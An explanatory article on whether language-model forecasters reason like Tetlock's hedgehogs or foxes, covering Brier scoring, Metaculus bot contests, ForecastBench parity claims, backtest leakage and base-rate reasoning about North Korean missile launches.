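# Do Language Model Forecasters Reason Like Hedgehogs or Foxes?

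## What human forecasting research means by hedgehogs and foxes

In research on political forecasting, a hedgehog is an expert who explains most events with one big idea, trusts that idea and is slow to change their mind. A fox weighs many partial ideas against each other and changes their mind readily. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the words this meaning in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his account of two decades of experts' predictions, in which the foxes forecast better. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also estimate probabilities for elections, wars and prices and give reasons for them, so we can ask whether they make the same mistakes as hedgehogs.

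The terms come from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote in a surviving fragment that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin borrowed the line for an essay on Tolstoy, published as a short book in 1953. He classed Plato and Dante as hedgehogs and Aristotle and Shakespeare as foxes. He found Tolstoy harder to classify, and described him as a fox by nature who believed that one ought to be a hedgehog. Berlin later said that he had meant the scheme as an intellectual game but that people had taken it seriously. Tetlock was one of them, and he turned the scheme into a questionnaire.

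### Two decades of expert predictions

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends" (quoted in Tschoegl and Armstrong's 2007 *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). They were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, according to Tetlock and the author Dan Gardner in *About this Issue* (2011), part of an online symposium at Cato Unbound. On average they had more than 12 years' experience in their specialties. All of them took part anonymously, and the economist Robin Hanson, another contributor to the symposium, remarked that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to recruit them.

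The questions concerned public events with checkable outcomes, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, whether a Republican or a Democrat would win the presidency, and whether open war would break out on the Korean peninsula. The experts answered with probabilities, on topics inside and outside their own fields, and most questions came due within one, three or five years. By 2003 Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts. He and Gardner put the number of predictions at about 28,000. The two figures probably differ only in how the forecasts were counted, since a question with three possible answers yields three probabilities.

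Tetlock used 13 statements to place each expert on a scale from hedgehog to fox. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz* reproduces them, with Tetlock's weights rescaled to whole points. The weights came from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a common dimension behind many correlated answers. The heaviest item, worth 7 of the 54 points, explains Berlin's distinction and asks experts where they would place themselves. Agreeing that politics is more like a cloud than a clock moves an expert toward the fox end, as does usually seeing how both sides of a conflict could be right. Disliking questions that have many possible answers moves an expert toward the hedgehog end, as does believing that people more often drop good ideas too early than cling to bad ones too long. Totals range from −54 (complete hedgehog) to 54 (complete fox).

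The experts differed in their explanations as well as their scores. Tetlock and Gardner write in Cato Unbound that hedgehogs used one analytical tool across domains, built up momentum behind a preferred conclusion, and were far more likely to call something certain or impossible. Hedgehogs often used the word "moreover", while foxes often used "however". The journalist David Epstein gives an example of how foxes reason in an article excerpted in New Savanna's *"Foxes" are better at predicting the future than "hedgehogs"* (2019). In the last years of the Soviet Union, some scholars drew on both sides of the argument, agreeing that Gorbachev was a real reformer and that the Soviet state had lost its legitimacy outside Russia. A few of them concluded that the Soviet Union would soon collapse and that the reforms would cause it.

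### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 70% is hard to fault, because the forecaster can always point to the other 30%. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, most often with the Brier score. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* questions:

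Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Brier scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they really believe. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) uses this version, so a 75% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.125 there instead of 0.0625.

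Suppose a hedgehog and a fox each answer ten questions. The hedgehog says 90% every time and the fox says 60% every time. Six of the ten events happen, so both are right six times. The hedgehog's squared error is 0.01 on each of those six questions and 0.81 on each of the other four, for an average of 0.33. The fox's squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, for an average of 0.24. The hedgehog would have done better by answering 50% every time, which would have averaged 0.25.

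Grouping the forecasts by stated probability shows where the difference arises. If *n* forecasts share the probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of those events happened, while *F* is the fraction that happened over all the questions, then:

Brier score = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*p* − *f*)² − Σ (*n*/*N*)(*f* − *F*)² + *F*(1 − *F*)

The first term measures calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The second term, which lowers the score, measures discrimination, or how much higher the forecaster's probabilities are for events that happen than for events that do not. The last term, *F*(1 − *F*), measures the difficulty of the questions, which is the same for everyone who answers them and greatest when half the events happen.

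In the example, difficulty contributes 0.24 to both scores. Discrimination contributes nothing, because each forecaster gave the same probability to every event. The whole gap of 0.09 is the hedgehog's calibration error, (0.9 − 0.6)². A third forecaster might say 80% for five of the events, four of which happen, and 40% for the other five, two of which happen. This forecaster is as well calibrated as the fox but can also discriminate, and scores 0.20. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because a formula fitted to the hedgehog's record could turn every 90% into 60% but could not separate events to which the hedgehog gave the same probability.

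A forecast also depends heavily on its starting probability. A base rate is how often similar events have happened in comparable situations, and the comparison class is the set of past cases that supplies it. Forecasters take the outside view when they judge a case by its comparison class, and the inside view when they rely on the details of the case itself. Mellers and colleagues describe a question on whether the price of Brent crude oil futures would pass $115 by a given date. A forecaster taking the outside view would ask how far the price has to move and how often it has moved that far in that much time. One taking the inside view might look at a current dispute among oil producers. Base rates also have to fit the period in question. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of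 a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, so a forecast of 1% for the century would be far too low even though the yearly rate is right.

### What Tetlock found

Jason Collins reports in his blog notes on *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes outperformed hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. The lead in discrimination matters because caution alone could have produced the lead in calibration. An expert who always forecasts close to the base rate will look well calibrated without distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

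The margins appear in Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blogger's summary of the book. The table gives them on Tetlock's accuracy scale, where higher scores are better, the average expert scores zero, and random guessing scores just below zero.

| Forecaster or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's past | 0.035 |
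| Aggressive extrapolation from each case's past | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts together | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, restrictive version | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, expansive version | −0.045 |

The hedgehogs did worse than chance. The foxes did somewhat better than chance but worse than a rule that predicts more of the same, although the best foxes came close to it. Autoregressive distributed lag models, which are statistical models that predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, did far better than both groups. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, compared with about 20% for the best human forecasters. Base rates did not automatically help. The two rules that copied the frequencies of the recent past did no better than the hedgehogs, so the usefulness of a base rate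 depends on the class and period it comes from.

Little else about the experts predicted their accuracy. According to Overcoming Bias, education, years of experience, access to classified information and whether they leaned left or right made no significant difference, and the better-known experts did slightly worse.

Hedgehogs were less accurate inside their own fields than on subjects they knew less well, while foxes benefited from expertise. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions (a few years ahead) within their specialties, according to Validea's *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It*, and they got worse with experience. A plausible reason is that knowledge gives hedgehogs more material for defending their big idea. Politically extreme hedgehogs also did far worse than moderate ones, while extremity hardly affected foxes' accuracy. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues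 later scored some questions from the same project over 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to borders. They had no measure of who was a hedgehog or a fox, so nobody knows whether the foxes' lead lasts that long.

Tetlock and Gardner grant in Cato Unbound that when something very surprising happens, such as a sudden collapse in growth, some hedgehog can usually claim to have predicted it, and that hedgehogs account for a disproportionate share of these hits. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms. If one of twenty possible disasters strikes, a hedgehog who gave each a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25, and a fox who gave each a 5% chance gets about 0.05, where lower is better. The Brier score treats a missed disaster and a false alarm as the same kind of error. A government that would rather prepare for nineteen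 crises that never come than miss the twentieth might still want the hedgehog's advice, and Tetlock and Gardner call that a value judgment.

Foxes were more prone than hedgehogs to some errors. Tetlock asked experts to consider alternative scenarios, hoping to make them more open-minded. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not suit them, and their accuracy did not change, but foxes became less accurate because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities. Tschoegl and Armstrong add that Tetlock could lead more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that summed to more than one, which is a logical error.

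### Objections and replies

Foxes are modestly more accurate than hedgehogs. On the scale in the table, they lead hedgehogs by 0.04 and trail the best statistical models by 0.055. The most quoted contrast, in which the best foxes explain 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, compares the two extremes and so overstates the gap between a typical fox and a typical hedgehog. Tetlock and Gardner wrote that foxes beat random guessing, and sometimes the extrapolation rule, but "not by a wide margin". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues have also complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly experts in general had done. Tetlock defends the distinction because thinking style had the strongest connection with accuracy of all the characteristics he tried.

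A related complaint is that the labels suggest two kinds of people, although the questionnaire scores people on a continuous scale. The National Interest's *Outfoxing the Pundits* calls this a rough continuum with a prototype at each end, and Tetlock and Gardner also describe the groups as overlapping but statistically distinguishable. The labels do little harm as names for the ends of the scale, but they mislead when used to classify individuals, because an expert near the middle may be stubborn about evidence yet modest about probabilities.

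The scale also relies on experts' descriptions of themselves, and its most heavily weighted item almost asks them outright whether they are hedgehogs or foxes. Few intellectuals would like to admit to being narrow-minded. But the scores matched what Tetlock observed himself, such as experts' use of "moreover" and "however" in their explanations. They were also consistent with his separate test of how experts revised their beliefs.

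Two defenders of hedgehogs in the Cato Unbound symposium argued that Tetlock had tested the wrong thing. One of them, the finance professor John Cochrane, distinguished unconditional forecasts (will unemployment fall next quarter?) from conditional ones (how much would a trillion-dollar stimulus add to output?). He said that economists mostly work on conditional forecasts, for which a few firm principles work better than a muddle of perspectives. His example was Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would lead to stagflation. Tetlock and Gardner thought the idea was worth testing but doubted it. When a conditional forecast fails, the forecaster can say that the government never quite adopted the policy in question, as experts in the original study did. Tetlock and Gardner also knew of no evidence that experts predict policy changes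 better than they predict the results, and they knew of evidence that people become less accurate as they judge longer chains of events. Hanson suggested scoring only the forecasts whose conditions came true, which would work but would require an even larger study than Tetlock's. Friedman's forecast is weak evidence for Cochrane's view because it is a single success picked out afterwards.

In *Judging Judgment* (2010), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that Tetlock chose experts more for their knowledge of facts than for their command of theory and method, so forecasters who apply general laws never had an equal chance. His own procedure combines the two styles. He asks specialists only for facts about who wants to influence a decision, what outcome each party favours, and how much power each has. He then feeds the answers into a single model from game theory, the mathematics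 of strategic choice. He puts its accuracy at about 90%. Tetlock and Gardner wanted a neutral referee to compare it with the average forecast of the same specialists, since a simple average often beats 80% or more of the individuals in it.

The 2005 finding largely survives this objection. Tetlock measured how people forecast from ideas in their heads, without a formal model, and in his own results formal models forecast better than all of the people. A single theory written as equations, with a spread of probabilities around each prediction, isn't subject to the habits that made hedgehogs forecast poorly.

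### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next study was a better test of the self-report problem. In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, launched a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers needed a bachelor's degree but no expertise in politics. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work in teams and some to receive training, and Mellers et al. (2014) report that it produced the best forecasts two years in a row. After the first year the organisers put the top 2% of forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, into five elite teams.

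Their skill was mostly real. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 questions. They picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions and followed them through the rest. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for two years.

Each volunteer also answered one question about Berlin's animals, on a scale from very fox-like to very hedgehog-like. The answers had a correlation of 0.09 with Brier scores. The more hedgehog-like volunteers did slightly worse, which agrees with Tetlock, but the correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation between forecasters, and the researchers did not count it as significant. A longer test of open-minded thinking had a nearly equal correlation of 0.10, in the expected direction, which they did count as significant.

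This result is probably limited evidence against the original claim, because one self-rating is a much cruder measure than 13 weighted statements. The answers also bunched near the middle, which weakens any correlation, and the reported top score is 6, although the text describes a five-point scale. The volunteers were unusually bright and curious, so few of them may have been strong hedgehogs. Their behavior predicted accuracy much better than their self-ratings did. The number of forecasts a volunteer made on each question, a rough measure of how often that person revised, correlated with accuracy at 0.49, and time spent deliberating correlated at 0.30. A forecaster's style is better judged from the forecasts and the reasons behind them than from a self-description.

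### The hedgehog profile

On this reading, "hedgehog" refers to five habits that can be checked separately. They occurred together often enough in Tetlock's experts to be given one name, but a forecaster can have some without the others. For example, a forecaster may consult ten theories and still be overconfident, or rely on one theory and state its probabilities cautiously.

1. One explanation. The forecaster's reasons all follow from a single idea, and considerations that point the other way drop out or serve as decoration. This is the core of Berlin's image and of Tetlock's questionnaire.

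2. Neglect of base rates. The forecaster starts from the story of the case and passes over how often such things happen. The human evidence here is less direct than for the other parts. LeCompte, in his chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that hedgehogs predicted too much change, which is what one would expect of people who find their own scenario more vivid than the record.

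3. Overconfidence. The probabilities are more extreme than the outcomes warrant, as with the 90% that comes true six times in ten. Overconfidence shows up in the calibration part of the Brier score, and a forecaster can have it along with good discrimination.

4. Slow revision. News that ought to move the forecast moves it too little. Tetlock told Edge (2013), an online magazine, that the pundits he studied were reluctant to change their minds when new evidence arrived.

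5. Dependence on a single perspective where a crowd would have many. Tschoegl and Armstrong point out that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts differed little from the average of the foxes'. Hedgehogs with opposite big ideas err in opposite directions, and averaging them removes much of the damage. That remedy is lost when there is only one hedgehog to ask, or when a hundred of them share the same idea.

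## How language model forecasters work and how accurate they are

A language model usually produces a forecast in several steps, and hedgehog-like reasoning can enter at any of them. The model may settle on one explanation, or the news it reads may cover only one side. Averaging the answers from several runs can also hide hedgehog-like reasoning that would be obvious in a single run.

### From question to probability

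In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest for AI forecasters, or bots. One question was whether OpenAI would file the first document for a stock market listing with US regulators before March 15. Each question comes with a paragraph of background, the criteria for a "yes" and some fine print. For comparison, Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which copy all of that text into a prompt, the written instructions a model receives.

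The model also needs recent news, because its training data stops some months before the question opens. The best of Metaculus' own bots used a news search service, AskNews, and pasted its summary into the prompt as the work of a research assistant. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the platform's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that AIA Forecaster's Brier score became 3.6 times worse in a live test when its developers removed search. A model that reasons well may therefore still forecast badly because of what it read.

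Metaculus published its prompt for yes/no questions along with its analysis of the contest. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and two scenarios, one that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt also includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world changes slowly most of the time. The last line of the answer must be a probability from 0 to 100%.

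A bot that follows these instructions will look somewhat like a fox, whatever the model would have done without them. The two scenarios make it consider both sides. The advice about the status quo discourages it from predicting too much change, which was one of the hedgehogs' faults. On the OpenAI question, the status quo was that no filing existed, so the advice favored "no".

Assuming that things will stay the same is a poor strategy where change is fast. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI went on to solve one.

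The same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Metaculus' bots therefore make five forecasts for each question and combine them. If the five are 4%, 6%, 7%, 10% and 30%, the median is 7% and the mean is 11.4%, so the result also depends on how they are combined. Some developers then adjust the combined number with a formula fitted to past forecasts, or cap it to keep it from getting too close to 0% or 100%.

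### The model and the harness

Developers call the software around a model a harness or a scaffold. It searches for news, runs the model several times and combines the answers. Metaculus' own bots use a simple harness, and competitors build much more elaborate ones. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 contest, says the bot runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines the answers from several runs.

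The startup Cassi AI uses a more elaborate system, which breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. If the final rationale weighs many views, a reader could not tell whether each model weighed them or whether each model argued for one view and the models disagreed.

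In the first contests the harness made little difference. Metaculus' simple bots finished fourth in the third quarter of 2024, first in the first quarter of 2025 and second in the second quarter of 2025, and the choice of model explained most of the differences between entrants. By the fall of 2025 most bot makers were using one of the strongest models available, and harnesses began to account for more of the difference in their scores. The top five bots with harnesses beat a simple bot running the same model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus' peer score, which compares forecasters who answered the same questions. The strongest models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so this lead equals roughly six months to a year of progress in models. Metaculus estimated it at about nine months.

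In Spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus' own bots reached the top ten, and only one reached the top 20. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

Metaculus isolates the model's contribution by running many models on one prompt. In Spring 2026 it compared 65 of these bots, and one running GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 points with a large allowance for reasoning and 6.2 at its default setting, and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 and 6.5 respectively. More reasoning probably helped, although the margins of error overlap. These bots are better subjects than the contest winners for studying how models reason, because they differ only in the model and its settings. But the prompt gives all of them advice about the status quo, so their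 forecasts can't show whether a model would have given the status quo weight without that advice.

### Bots against Pros

Metaculus also compares bots with its Pro forecasters, whom it selects for their forecasting records. In Spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions about events due between January and May. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. To avoid favouring bots that had been lucky on the shared questions, it formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

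The head-to-head score depends on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it *b* and the Pros gave it *p*, then on a yes/no question:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If the bots said 70% and the Pros said 80%, the bots score −13.4 if the event happened and +40.5 if it did not. The second score is positive because the bots gave 30% to the actual outcome and the Pros gave it only 20%. Like the Brier score, this score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A team that gave 1% to something that happened, when its opponents gave 10%, scores −230 on that question.

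Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score in each contest that included Pros:

| Contest | Bot team's score per question | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If all the questions had been yes/no, the Q2 2025 score would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The Summer 2026 score would mean about 0.3% less. The p-value for the Summer gap is 0.935, so two equally good teams would usually finish at least that far apart by luck. The Pros may still be slightly better, since the 95% confidence interval for Spring, −4.87 to 2.37, is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

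That interval was also less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the two contests had nearly the same number of shared questions (99 and 93). The teams' forecasts must therefore have become much more alike on individual questions. Bots may have learned to forecast as Pros do, but Metaculus' review notes that Pros now use language models too, so the contests compare bots with people who may have consulted similar models. The review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%.

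The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the Spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The same pattern appears in the example of 80% against 70%, where the more confident team gains a little when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong. So the Pros may have been somewhat more confident than the bots, which would be evidence against the bot team being overconfident. But a few unusual questions could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the totals alone.

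Individual Pros have kept a clearer lead. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot. In Summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

A second Metaculus competition, the Metaculus Cup, is mainly for human forecasters. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes. In the Spring 2026 Cup, a system from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus' own bot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simple prompt, came 33rd among 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it had answered that many too. A high rank in the Cup therefore partly reflects how many questions an entrant answers, and a bot can easily answer them all.

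Bots did even better in the Summer Cup. On August 20, before the contest ended, a bot named laertes was in first place with 661 points, 40 more than the leading human, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports these standings but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, and had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

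De Neufville credits the bots' improvement largely to the amount they can read. Preseen's system worked through election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. A model can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. A hedgehog who reads that much may do well on a question that depends on a published fact, so a high rank is weak evidence that a bot reasons like a fox.

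Hedgehogs also have little opportunity to fail on the contest questions. Tetlock's hedgehogs did worst on questions a few years ahead in their own specialties, but every question in the Spring contest came due within about four months. Slow revision also does little harm, since Metaculus (2026) does not require bots to update their forecasts in these contests. The results do not extend to the conditional questions on which John Cochrane expected firm principles to work best. Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his November 2026 article.

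### ForecastBench and the parity dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other main test, ForecastBench, which Tetlock co-authored. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program writes from templates using public data on share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and Wikipedia pages. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Developers may use any harness on the main leaderboard.

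In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The leading system, Cassi's, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute had expected market questions to be harder for AI because they often concern novel events that require judgment, while dataset questions depend more on looking up figures and working out base rates. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

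However, the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the leading systems made theirs much later. To compare them, the institute estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's squared error. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's price. Suppose the market gives an event 80%, a forecaster gives it 90%, and it happens. The market's squared error is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.01, so the adjusted score is −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

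This adjustment is at the centre of a dispute with Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published the same month, objects that the institute compared improving machines with a human record that had not been updated since 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better than individuals. The company further disputes that market questions test judgment. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and data on past goals and temperatures help with both.

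The institute accepts part of this criticism. It agrees that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. In July it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Alexander still cited the July result in his November 19 review of the field.

Metaculus' contests partly answer the objection about the old baseline, because their Pros forecast the same questions in the same months as the bots. The best bots nearly matched the Pros there too. Good Judgment cited Metaculus in support of its own view in July, writing that Pros had led every quarterly contest by a large margin, but Metaculus did not publish the much closer Spring result until that September. The objection about teamwork remains, because neither test shows how bots would do against superforecasters who argue with one another and update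 their forecasts for months.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another doubt, from a survey the institute published in February 2026. One superforecaster pointed out that with so many systems entering, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. Luck could explain a single winner, but it is a weaker explanation for similar results from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, and from 17 submissions on dataset questions. The median superforecaster in the survey expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, but AI probably reached parity five months after the survey was published.

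### Tests that leak the answer

Metaculus and ForecastBench ask about events that have not happened yet, so developers must wait for the outcomes to score a model. Many use backtesting instead, testing the model on questions that have already been resolved. They try to give it only information from before the outcome, but sometimes the answer reaches the model anyway, which is called leakage.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the choice of questions alone can leak outcomes. Suppose a researcher in 2026 tests a model on whether an event will happen before 2030, and already has the answer. The answer must be "yes", because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2030. A model given the test date could assign a probability of 100% without any evidence about the event. To prevent this, the paper recommends using only questions for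 which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

A less obvious leak occurs when a program writes questions from later news. If a company shut down in 2024, newspapers wrote little about it in 2025, so the program will produce few questions about its 2025 results. The presence of a company in the questions is therefore a hint that it survived, which someone forecasting live in 2024 would not have had.

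Search engines also leak information about later events, even with a date limit. Paleka and colleagues describe a search that was limited to dates before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article predated the attack but was relevant to the query only because of it, so its appearance in the results revealed that something had happened.

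Models also cannot reliably ignore what they learned in training. Metaculus' review cites an experiment in which researchers told models to pretend they did not know the outcomes. The experiment found a 52% gap in Brier scores between pretended and real ignorance.

These problems weaken several early claims that AI had matched the best humans. Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their system on 177 settled Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that the crowd's forecasts did not receive; its raw score was 0.0999. The researcher Danny Halawi found that the result did not hold on other questions. The evidence for AIA Forecaster is stronger. It scored 0.108 on two settled ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, and its developers found leaks in only 1.65% of its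 search results. They also tested it live on 64 markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

Leakage is a bigger problem for a study of reasoning style than for a forecasting contest, because it makes confident, hedgehog-style forecasts more accurate. A model that has seen part of the answer can argue for that one outcome, give it a 95% probability and be right. Its written reasons would then show how it explains a known outcome, which is much easier than predicting an unknown one.

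### Copying the market price

Live tests have a different weakness. For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system could score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

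ForecastBench converts adjusted Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets about 50. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's published forecasts and scoring code to calculate that copying the displayed market price would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

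Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found 442 significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests, although the superforecasters and Cassi came close. These figures are Dominus' own calculations, and they use the market's price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price that entrants saw.

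ForecastBench ran its baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. By Dominus' figures, their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Nearly all of their skill on market questions came from the price, and they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged. According to Dominus, the best models on market questions in the institute's own paper also all had access to the crowd's forecast. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

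A forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. A good forecaster with the same information as the market should often reach a similar number, and a system with web access might look up a live price by itself. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to disagree. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored better than the copier, which suggests that they contribute something beyond the price.

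The Financial Times backtested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, where the market is hard to beat. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports that the system did about as well as the market but no better. According to its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers, and before the September 2025 meeting it listed two of them as its outside view. A market price combines the opinions of many traders, so a system that adopts it gains much of a fox's accuracy. But the traders have weighed the ideas, so the forecast reveals little about how the model would reason without market prices.

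## Whether models start from base rates

Tetlock's hedgehogs began with the story of a case and predicted too much change. A forecaster who begins with a base rate instead chooses a comparison class, counts how often the event happened in it, converts the count into a probability for the period in question, and only then adjusts for what is special about the present case.

### From past cases to a probability

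In 2019 IARPA, which had launched the earlier forecasting tournament, ran another that included a question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues contrast two of the reasons forecasters gave. One forecaster wrote that when Kim Jong Un "feels ignored he goes to great lengths" to get attention. Another wrote that the last known launch of such a missile had been in 2017.

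The remark about Kim may well be true, but it would support a forecast of 20% as easily as one of 80%. Kim may have felt ignored in 2018 too, when he launched no such missile. The remark about 2017 leads to a number. Suppose that launches happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *λ* per year. The probability of at least one launch in *t* years is then:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

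The question covers 103 days, so *t* is 0.28. The rate depends on the comparison class, and one possible class is the time since the last launch. From the start of 2018 until the question's period began, North Korea went 535 days without a launch. That gives a rate of zero and a forecast of 0%, which is too confident for a country that has launched such missiles before. A common fix is to count half a launch instead of none, which gives a rate of 0.34 a year and a probability of 9%. Counting one whole launch would give 17.5%, so with a record this short the forecast depends heavily on the choice of fix.

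Another possible reference class is the previous ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster counts 20 launches in that time, which gives a rate of 2 a year and a probability of 43%. But a country that is developing a missile may test it several times in a few months, which breaks the assumption that launches are independent. If the 20 launches fell into eight bursts, the rate of bursts would be 0.8 a year and the probability of a new one would be 20%.

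All of these are reasonable ways to count, and they give estimates from 9% to 43%. The short period reflects whatever had stopped the launches since 2017, but it contains little data. The ten years contain more data, but some of it comes from times when North Korea was behaving quite differently. A fox would probably calculate several of these figures and choose a number between them. Karvetski and colleagues accept that a crude comparison class can group unlike cases, and that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate. They expect the outside view to be more accurate across many questions.

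The remark about Kim becomes useful at the last step, once the forecaster has a probability to adjust. A probability of 9% equals odds of about 1 to 10. If Kim felt ignored twice as often before launches as at other times, the remark would double the odds to 2 to 10, or 17%.

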